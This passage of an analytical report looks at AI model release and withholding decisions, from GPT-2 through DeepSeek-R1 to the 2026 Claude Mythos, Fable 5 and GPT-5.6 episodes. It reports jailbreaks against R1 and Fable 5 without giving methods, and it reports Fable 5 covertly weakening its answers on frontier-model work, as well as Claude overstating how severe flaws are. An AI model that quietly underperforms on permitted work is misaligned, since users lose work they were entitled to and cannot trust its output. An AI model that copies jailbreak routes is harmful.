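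Defenses made less progress during the nine months. In August OpenAI wrote that a usable detector of machine-written text would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The detector it released in November caught about 95% of the full model's output. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and machines wrote one text in every hundred, people would have written about five of every six texts it flagged. OpenAI said the detector wasn't accurate enough to use alone.

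No shock followed GPT-2's release, but the model was too weak to do much damage, so its release is poor evidence about the effects of withholding a dangerous model. The replications are more informative, because a developer can't keep a model's capabilities to itself for long when two students can replicate it for $50,000. Training a frontier model now costs far more, so fewer organizations can copy one from scratch.

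### OpenAI and Miles Brundage on what GPT-2 shows

In its 2025 safety statement, OpenAI attributed its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 to its former belief that AGI would arrive in one leap. One of the people behind the release rejected that account.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, co-signed the 2019 GPT-2 announcement. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his objections to the company's later account of the release. Brundage said that nobody had based the decision on a belief in a sudden AGI. OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which he considered fully consistent with the iterative deployment that the company now contrasts it with. He added that many security experts thanked OpenAI for its caution at the time.

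He worried more about the next decision than about the history. He thought the statement put the burden of proof on people who raise concerns, so that they look alarmist and need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger while the company keeps releasing models. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. In its announcement, OpenAI gave misuse as its reason for withholding the full model and didn't mention a leap to AGI. It also said it expected safety and security concerns to grow over time, which fits a view of gradual change better than one of a sudden leap. But Brundage overstated how well the release fitted the later doctrine. In February OpenAI said only that it was withholding the full model and would discuss its strategy again in six months. It didn't announce the plan to release larger versions in stages until May.

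OpenAI may have conceded part of this by changing its wording. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes the statement as saying the company "didn't release the model", whereas OpenAI's present text says it "initially didn't". Mowshowitz argues that the caution looks silly only in hindsight. Critics in 2019 wanted the full model as a free download at once, when nobody knew what people would do with it. He says iterative deployment is supposed to test whether a model is harmless while the developer can still turn it off.

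That defense only partly fits GPT-2. OpenAI published the weights of every version it released, so it couldn't have turned any of them off, only stopped before the next size. The Brown students' copy also weakens the claim that caution prevented harm, since it made the full-size model's abilities public in August and no wave of misuse followed. OpenAI could probably have released the full GPT-2 in February without serious consequences, but it didn't know that at the time, and the delay did little harm.

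Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often, with minor changes between them. GPT-2's four sizes met that condition unusually well because OpenAI had trained them all before releasing any. A company usually can't release a new frontier model in four steps like this, although it can sell smaller or restricted versions first.

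### ChatGPT and the model developers already had

On November 30, 2022, OpenAI put ChatGPT online as a free "research preview". It had a million users within five days, and UBS analysts estimated that 100 million people used it in January. New York City's schools blocked it that month, then lifted the ban in May. Google, which had mostly withheld its own conversational models from the public, announced a competitor, Bard, in February.

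Developers had been using models similar to ChatGPT long before its release, even though it looks like the clearest example of a stored-up shock. Schools, newspapers and the largest technology companies had to react within weeks, but OpenAI had been giving developers and researchers access to its models through a programming interface since June 2020, starting with GPT-3. In January 2022 it released InstructGPT, a model tuned to follow instructions.

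Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made ChatGPT for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year before ChatGPT. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said standard tests showed no substantial difference in raw ability between the models, but ChatGPT was easier to access and use. Their colleague Liam Fedus said the team had added some conversational data and adjusted the training process a bit.

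These changes still mattered. A model that only continues text may answer a question with more questions, so users have to set up the prompt carefully. In a 2024 interview with Patel, Schulman said that people preparing training data had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should talk, but much less idea of what it meant to complete a text helpfully. Training on conversations therefore made the model more consistent and better at recognizing its own limits.

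Patel asked whether anyone could have built ChatGPT from the models OpenAI already offered. "Not exactly," Schulman replied. He said someone able to fine-tune GPT-3.5, the model underneath ChatGPT, could have come decently close, but only after several rounds of training with people correcting the output. Putting a chat window on the instruction-following model that OpenAI released shortly before ChatGPT would have been simpler and also come close, although that model was less accurate about facts and about its own limits.

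OpenAI had held back only a little. GPT-3.5 finished training at the beginning of 2022, and the company spent most of that year working on the chat version and testing it with friends and family. Without the private testing, the surprise would have come a few months earlier. It came mainly from a free website and a chat format that people could use without instructions. In this report's terms, the hidden gap was small and the absorption gap was large.

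The ChatGPT case also shows a weakness in the claim that earlier releases help society adjust. There was public evidence of what language models could do for almost two and a half years before ChatGPT, and from late 2021 developers in supported countries could sign up without a waiting list. Teachers, editors and most legislators learned very little from this. In the previous section's toy model, society starts adjusting to the best public model as soon as it is released. But release leads to adjustment only when the people who need to adjust try the model, so one that only programmers use does almost nothing to prepare a school.

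People seem to have adjusted fairly quickly once they tried ChatGPT. New York City's public schools, for example, reversed their ban on it within five months. That supports Sutskever's view that seeing AI work persuades people in a way that reading about it doesn't. It also means a company hoping to prepare the public would do better to demonstrate a model widely than to list it in a catalog for developers.

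OpenAI's staff hadn't expected this either. They considered GPT-3.5 safe enough, so they prepared for the launch much as they had for earlier models, with some extra attempts to make the system misbehave. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven that people who work on models all the time forget how surprising they can be to outsiders. The team had compared ChatGPT's unwanted output with that of models already in use and found nothing new, but it hadn't predicted how many people would use ChatGPT. A company could make the same mistake if it tests only a model's abilities when deciding whether to hold it back.

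OpenAI did learn about misuse by giving developers access. In an account of its first two years of selling access, it wrote that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. It had worried about political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies. Internal testing would probably not have revealed how common these uses were, and this experience is the best evidence from the period for releasing models in order to learn about them.

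Anthropic did have a comparable chat model. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of deploying it publicly, because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI. Anthropic began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk.

Anthropic's eventual release of Claude didn't cause a jump, because OpenAI had already caused it with ChatGPT. Withholding Claude may have delayed the rush into chatbots by some months, but it didn't prepare anyone for it, since the public knew little about Claude. A developer that withholds a model alone can't control when others release similar ones, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later without consulting Anthropic.

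### GPT-4, finished before ChatGPT appeared

When ChatGPT came out, OpenAI already had a much stronger model, GPT-4, which Schulman told Patel had finished training in August 2022. Staff were excited by the first versions tuned to follow instructions, which occasionally gave amazing answers. But they also invented facts and sometimes produced what Schulman called "pretty unhinged" output, so OpenAI didn't consider them ready for the public.

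OpenAI launched GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, about seven months after training ended. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes six months of safety research, risk assessment and improvement before the launch. The report's test scores give some idea of how far ahead the unreleased GPT-4 was of the model behind ChatGPT.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 70.0% | 86.4% |
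| GSM-8K (school mathematics problems) | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 48.1% | 67.0% |

GPT-3.5 failed more than two in five of the mathematics problems, and GPT-4 failed fewer than one in ten. Some of that gain may have come from training on similar problems, since OpenAI had included part of the practice set in GPT-4's training data. The improvement was still far bigger than the one from InstructGPT to ChatGPT, which Schulman had called insubstantial on standard tests.

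GPT-4 still surprised the public less than ChatGPT had. Schools and employers had already spent more than three months with ChatGPT, and at first most people could reach GPT-4 only through a $20-a-month subscription or Bing. But GPT-4 did alarm people who followed AI closely. On March 22 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of any model more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

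This case supports both early release and withholding. OpenAI released ChatGPT while it tested the stronger GPT-4, so when GPT-4 arrived people already knew what a chatbot was and that it makes things up. The adjustment would probably have been harder if GPT-4 had been their first chatbot. Withholding GPT-4 for seven months of testing also did no visible harm. The public could prepare for it by using ChatGPT, which was reasonably close.

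GPT-4 was also not fully withheld before its launch. In February, Microsoft opened a chat service in its Bing search engine to people on a waiting list, and on GPT-4's launch day it confirmed that the service had been running an early version of the model. In long conversations, the service had threatened some users and told a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Members of the public had therefore used an early GPT-4 for about five weeks, in a rougher form than the version OpenAI was still refining.

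OpenAI considered waiting longer. According to the technical report, the company asked expert forecasters what would affect "acceleration risk", the danger that the launch would hasten a race between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this risk, as would a quieter launch. OpenAI did not wait the six months. The report adds that the company had learned from recent deployments that a quiet launch does little to reduce the risk when people can easily try a new ability. It doesn't name a product there, but the obvious example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched with almost no publicity.

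One condition from the previous section is that closing an overhang early must not make later progress faster. In this forecast, a developer's own advisers expected release to fail that condition, at least to some degree. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about ChatGPT. He thinks that its main effects were to start a surge of AI spending and bring OpenAI money and attention, and that these have little to do with whether progress is gradual. If he is right, ChatGPT's launch, which did the most to prepare the public for GPT-4, also made later models arrive sooner.

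### How LLaMA leaked and what people built on it

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights under a license that barred commercial use. A week later, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the weights. Meta sent takedown requests, but by then it had no way to find all the copies.

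The year before, Stability AI, a British company, had planned to let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on a server before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after that first step. Both Stability AI and Meta lost control of weights they had meant to release in stages. Meta had sent files to many approved researchers, any one of whom could leak them. A developer that gives chosen customers access through its own servers doesn't run this particular risk, since its customers never hold the weights.

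Within about a week of the leak, the Bulgarian developer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that ran the smaller versions of the leaked model on an ordinary laptop. On March 13, a group at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA trained on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. The work cost less than $600. The group soon took its public demonstration offline, citing the cost of running it and the limits of its content filter. At the end of the month, researchers from several universities presented Vicuna, which they had trained on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

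Using GPT-4 as the judge, the Vicuna team estimated that its model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but it called the evaluation unscientific. Such comparisons made LLaMA look closer to the frontier than it was, because a small model can learn the tone of a good answer more easily than the facts. On MMLU, Meta's largest LLaMA scored 63.4%, below GPT-3.5 and 23 points below GPT-4. On HumanEval, it solved 23.7% of the programming tasks, about half as many as GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had finished training around a year before the leak, so LLaMA was at least a year behind the best models that existed, and probably more.

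The leak gave the public no new level of ability, because anyone could already use a better model for free through ChatGPT. It did give people the control that comes with having the weights. The original LLaMA hadn't been trained to refuse requests, so users had no refusal training to remove.

In June 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticizing the company's precautions and warning of fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations. The documented harm was much more limited. That month The Washington Post reported on sexually explicit chatbots built on LLaMA. In July the security firm SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals for writing scam emails. But its seller said it ran on GPT-J, a weaker model that had been free to download since 2021, so it didn't depend on the leak.

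No disaster is known to have followed the leak, but there was probably more misuse than anyone recorded. People who run a model on their own computers leave no records with its developer, and an investigator who finds a fraudulent email usually can't tell which model wrote it. Still, banks and security firms would have noticed a sudden large rise in successful attacks whatever software was behind it, and nobody traced such a rise to LLaMA. The leak evidently didn't deter Meta, which in July released a better version, Llama 2, as a free download that most companies could use commercially.

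The LLaMA leak supports the premise that abilities get out, and it shows how quickly a limited release of weights can fail. It barely tests whether the resulting jump in ability is dangerous, because LLaMA was less capable than ChatGPT, which was already public. A leak of GPT-4's weights that same week would have been a proper test, because GPT-4 was more capable than ChatGPT and had not yet been announced. People who cite LLaMA as proof that leaks are harmless, or that they are inevitable, tend to overlook this difference.

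### DeepSeek-R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, and the full o1 on December 5. DeepSeek therefore took about four months to surpass o1-preview with a model that anyone could download. On AIME 2024, a set of problems from a difficult American high-school mathematics contest, DeepSeek reported 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for the full o1. OpenAI had reported 44.6% for o1-preview.

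A week later, on January 27, investors sold technology shares heavily. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell 17% and lost about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any US company up to then. The Nasdaq Composite fell 3.1% and the broader S&P 500 fell 1.5%. Over the weekend before, DeepSeek's free app had risen to the top of Apple's US download chart.

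This was a real shock, and a rival's copy set it off, as the argument against withholding would predict. But American companies hadn't been withholding the ability. Paying customers had used o1-preview for four months and o1 for almost seven weeks. Investors were surprised that a Chinese company could build such a model despite US restrictions on chip exports, and that it seemed to have done so cheaply. They reasoned that if DeepSeek could manage with fewer chips, Nvidia might sell fewer.

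DeepSeek had published the cost figure that alarmed them a month earlier, on December 26, with V3, the model on which it built R1. It estimated that the computing for V3's training run would have cost $5.6 million at rental prices. It said this excluded earlier research and experiments, so the figure was never comparable with an American laboratory's whole budget. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote at the end of January that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that DeepSeek had roughly matched, at a lower cost, American models that were seven to ten months old. He argued that this was roughly in line with the normal decline in costs. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls, but he was at least comparing the cost of one training run with that of another.

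DeepSeek hadn't hidden its progress either. It had let people try an early version of R1 on its website in November, ten weeks after the release of o1-preview. So DeepSeek had shown what the model could do, published the cost and released the weights before the market moved. Investors seem to have reacted when the app became famous. As with ChatGPT, the information had been public for some time, but the people who needed it hadn't taken it in.

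OpenAI had withheld two things, which may have made the surprise worse. The first was its method. It showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage, and published little about the training. DeepSeek developed its own method and described it openly. It gave the model mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting them right. Within days, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect on a number puzzle for about $30. People who had thought only OpenAI could discover how to build reasoning models had to change their minds within a week.

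The other was o3, the successor to o1. OpenAI had announced it on December 20 with a score of 96.7% on the same mathematics contest, far above R1's, but the public couldn't use the full model until April. Investors who compared R1 with the best American model on sale saw a tie. If o3 had been on sale in January, they would have seen a clear American lead, though not one of many months. Mowshowitz finds it "bizarre" that the exact timing of R1's release relative to other models mattered so much.

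An earlier launch of o3 might have softened the impression that China had caught up, but a stronger and even more expensive American model probably wouldn't have reassured investors about price. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Nvidia's shares recovered almost 9% the next day, and over the following months the large technology companies raised their spending on data centers.

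R1 also gave users the same control over the model that LLaMA had, so they could get answers that OpenAI would have blocked. When researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts with a standard method for getting around safeguards, R1 refused none. Neither withholding o1 nor releasing it earlier would have protected anyone from this. Defenders could have used the four months to prepare for a similar model without safeguards, but few people outside the industry had expected one so soon.

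## Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6: models held back by their makers and by the US government in 2026

GPT-2 was too weak to do much harm, and the public already had something better than LLaMA, so those episodes don't show what happens when a company holds back a dangerous model. Claude Mythos Preview is a much closer test, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave it only to organizations that would use it for defense, and two months later sold a restricted successor to everyone. The US government forced the successor off the market within three days, then asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

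| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version of Mythos Preview |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and a limited release, Project Glasswing |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public |
| June 12 | The US government issues an export-control order, and Anthropic shuts Fable 5 off |
| June 26 | OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners |
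| June 30 | The government lifts the order, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### Anthropic announces a model it won't sell

Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company therefore, for the first time, spent 24 hours testing a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely, to be sure it wouldn't damage internal systems. Later tests showed that the model could find "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws the software's developers don't know about, and write working attacks on them without human help.

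Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on how it tested a model, for Claude Mythos, which it did not intend to release to the public. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* calls this an unusual step. Anthropic's safety policy didn't require it to withhold the model. The company judged that catastrophic risks were low, and that the risk from new biological weapons would stay low even after a general release. It withheld the model mainly because of the risk of hacking.

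Anthropic gave limited access to Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 more organizations that maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had a head start on defense, having used the model for several weeks before the public announcement on April 7.

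Anthropic described three of the finds in detail, which the maintainers had already patched. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the third, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine.

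Anthropic said it eventually wanted to give all its users models of this class, once it had safeguards that blocked the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a weaker model. This was close to Toner's adaptation buffer, because the company delayed the models' release and told people they were coming.

### Government interest, and a break-in on the first day

US agencies wanted Mythos Preview quickly. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) cites Axios reports that the National Security Agency was already using it in April and that the White House was working on a version for other agencies. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for protecting US critical infrastructure, had no access.

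In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes the US and Britain, issued a joint warning about AI and hacking. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* quotes it: "The timeline is not years, it is months." By the end of that month the US government had also intervened in two releases. The April announcement probably contributed to both the warning and the interventions, which supports Christiano's view that evidence about a model can change minds before the public gets the model. It wasn't the only cause, since other strong models appeared in the same weeks.

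People without access to Mythos had to decide how far to trust Anthropic's claims about it. Altman called the company's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had access to Mythos Preview and reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a few people in a private Discord chat had been using the limited-release Mythos Preview without authorization since the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was online from Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had learned about by breaching the AI training startup Mercor. They told Bloomberg they had been building simple websites,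 and nobody reported any attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the intrusion had affected its own systems.

Unlike the people who downloaded LLaMA, the Discord group never had the model's weights, so Anthropic could cut it off. But Bloomberg reported that the group still had access two weeks after the announcement. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also said that China must already have got in, but the only evidence he offered was the Discord group's success.

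Giving more defenders access to a limited release also adds people who could leak it. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) that it would add about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so. The new organizations included power, water and healthcare providers, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

### How much the defenders fixed

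The partners quickly found flaws in their own software. By May 22 they had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical, according to the first progress report on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. A release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual.

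Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Outside security firms check many of the results before Anthropic reports them to each project's maintainers, who then have to confirm the problem, write a fix and release it. Users remain exposed until they install the update.

Anthropic publishes running totals on a dashboard and keeps a public ledger that lists each flaw it has reported or plans to report. The September figure for reports in this table comes from the ledger, and the other figures in the first three rows come from the dashboard.

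| Open-source flaws | May 22 | Early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | Not given | 202 | 217 |

Critics of Glasswing usually cite the last row. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, counted 217 flaws marked fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Garrity calls the result "a staggering failure" in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and stresses that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months.

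In *Glasswing* (2026), the German writer Patrick Cornelißen compares this count with Anthropic's dashboard. He explains that the dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic, while 217 is only the number marked "fixed" in the ledger. He also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertised its own products at the end of its article.

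The dashboard doesn't support Garrity's claim that fixes have stalled. It gained 208 patches between early September and November 2, about 26 a week, up from about 22 a week over the summer. But Anthropic sent reports much faster than maintainers could deal with them, so the number of reported flaws without a patch rose from about 1,500 in May to almost 4,500 in November. At 26 patches a week, maintainers would need more than three years to clear that backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

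Many of the reports may not need a fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an independent check, in many cases because maintainers had asked to see every finding. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 that he and his colleagues published, they rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and had yet to decide on nine. Claude also overstates how severe flaws are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

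Anthropic has acknowledged the bottleneck since May, when some maintainers asked it to slow down so that they had time to write patches. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) says people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. By November outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws as real, but the company had reported only 1,862 through that route. Anthropic (2026) says on its dashboard that it hasn't yet reported many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity. Some of these are duplicates, or problems the maintainers won't consider worth fixing, but the rest amount to a private list of working ways into other people's software, which a thief could use without access to Mythos.

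Other researchers kept finding the same flaws as Anthropic. In September Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and by November the ledger listed more than 1,600 duplicates. VulnCheck describes a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that another company, AISLE, found and helped fix well before Anthropic reported it. If other defenders can find these flaws without Mythos Preview, some attackers probably can too, so withholding the model doesn't protect software users from flaws that Anthropic has found but hasn't reported.

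Garrity also traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence of attacks using only two of them. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But we would also expect few attacks if defenders found the flaws first and fixed them before publication, so we can't tell from this figure which explanation is right.

These counts all leave out the flaws that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners fixed in their own products, which nobody outside those companies can count. Glasswing probably helped most where one organization owned the code, employed the engineers and could release the update itself. Public models seem to follow the same pattern, so access to the strongest model evidently mattered less than having someone to write and test the patch. In the three weeks before May 22, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities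 in their own code, while open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic's models had found in theirs.

### Fable 5 goes on sale without its hacking skills

On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. On June 9 it released Fable 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, was the same model with some safeguards removed.

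Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. When they detect one about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In its tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a "universal jailbreak", a method that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short trial.

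The two statements, made a week apart, are less contradictory than they look. On June 2 Anthropic said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. It then sacrificed much of the precision by using classifiers that redirected most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. This suggests the company could have released a similar version somewhat earlier by accepting the same false alarms, although it also needed time to test the classifiers.

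Anthropic had added another restriction. According to *Grounded*, an account of the model's first three days, Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the 319-page system card that Fable 5 would give weaker answers, without telling users, when it detected work on building frontier language models. Developers found out within hours. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI called the practice "appalling". Within two days, Anthropic apologized and promised to tell users whenever it limited an answer, but it kept the restriction, so the model on public sale still gave weaker answers on that kind of work than it could have.

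### The government orders a suspension

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. By 9:59 p.m., programs that called either model got an error message.

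The government was reacting to a jailbreak, reportedly discovered by Amazon, that let Fable 5 search for software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and, according to Techopedia, said researchers could get the same behavior from Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all still available. If that is right, the suspension provided very little protection. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this claim, but the government never published a detailed case for the order.

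The order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders in Glasswing. The government waited until the last full week of June to let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use it again. By contrast, Anthropic's own hold in April had increased defenders' access.

The government lifted the order on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on plans for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic had also retrained a classifier, and government testers found that it blocked the disputed technique in more than 99% of attempts. This is an improvement, but a determined attacker might still succeed by trying more than a hundred times.

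### GPT-5.6 and the executive order

In June, President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI. It set up a voluntary process in which developers show the government their most capable new models up to 30 days before release. News reports differ on when the 30 days end. Sobhan says they run until trusted partners get the model, but Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, says they run until the public gets it. Under Sobhan's reading, a company could have to wait again between the limited release and the public one.

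GPT-5.6 was an early test of how voluntary the process would be. After OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's abilities, the government asked it to start with a few approved partners, and OpenAI did so on June 26. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that officials were approving customers case by case. According to its sources, Lutnick also phoned Altman to warn him against a public release without approval. OpenAI had good reason to take that warning seriously, because the order against Anthropic had come two weeks earlier.

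OpenAI announced the arrangement in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), but wrote that this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and foreign partners who need them. It said it had agreed because this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, the department approved the release, and the public got GPT-5.6 on July 9, only 13 days after the preview began. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government* notes that the binding release standards the executive order called for still didn't exist. The approval covered only GPT-5.6, and no rule set how long OpenAI might have to wait to release its next model.

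GPT-5.6 also shows how quickly a rival caught up with Anthropic. OpenAI reported that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI reported this result 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and four months after Anthropic's staff began using it. On June 2, less than a month before OpenAI's report, Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have models of this class in 6 to 12 months.

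One benchmark isn't enough to show that the models are equal. In OpenAI's tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the software underneath Google's Chrome browser, Sol found bugs and some building blocks for an attack but didn't complete an attack on its own. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview could exploit unknown flaws in major browsers without help. Defenders had about three months, counting from the partners' first use in March, before a rival announced a model in the same range. Mozilla could fix a browser in that time, but the volunteers behind hundreds of open-source projects would need much longer to fix theirs.

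### Whether a shock built up

Fable 5's release didn't cause a security shock, but that doesn't show that the nine weeks of preparation prevented one. The public never got the model's hacking skills in usable form, because anyone who asked for help with an attack got Opus 4.8, which was already on sale. Anthropic's best model therefore remained better at hacking than anything the company offered the public after June 9. The classifiers may have done more to prevent a shock than the advance notice did. A freely downloadable model of similar ability would be a harder test of defenders' readiness.

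The release was a real jump for ordinary work. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on paid freelance projects, Fable 5 completed 16.1% to a professional standard, about twice as many as Opus 4.8. Glasswing had not prepared people for this, because its terms allowed partners to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. Designers and their clients knew for nine weeks that a stronger model existed but could not try it. Fable 5 still failed about five projects in six, so employers had time to adjust after the release.

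Anthropic also kept selling better models during the hold. The best public Claude was Opus 4.6 in April, and customers had Opus 4.8 by early June. This made the final step smaller than in the toy model, where public models don't improve during the hold.

The withheld model doesn't seem to have become much more capable during the hold either. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April and released Mythos 5 in June. It told partners that Mythos 5 would be comparable to Mythos Preview in most cases, or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price. Most of the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 therefore existed before the hold began. Anthropic may also have had a stronger model in June that it didn't mention, since its staff were using Model 2 heavily by August.

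Development continued during the government's holds too. The forecaster Eli Lifland argues in *Beware delaying public deployment* that the order against Fable 5 didn't delay development, although it may have delayed use inside Anthropic because it covered the company's foreign employees. He worries more broadly that companies will use hidden models to build the next ones, and he would delay public release only if development and internal use slowed as well.

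Fable 5 was off the market for less than three weeks, and GPT-5.6 was delayed by two. In the toy model even a month's hold adds only 2% to the harm, so neither delay can have stored up much of a shock. But the shutdown came less than five hours after the order, and businesses abruptly lost a model they had just begun to use. Greenberg Traurig advised its readers to check which of their internal tools called the models. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI.

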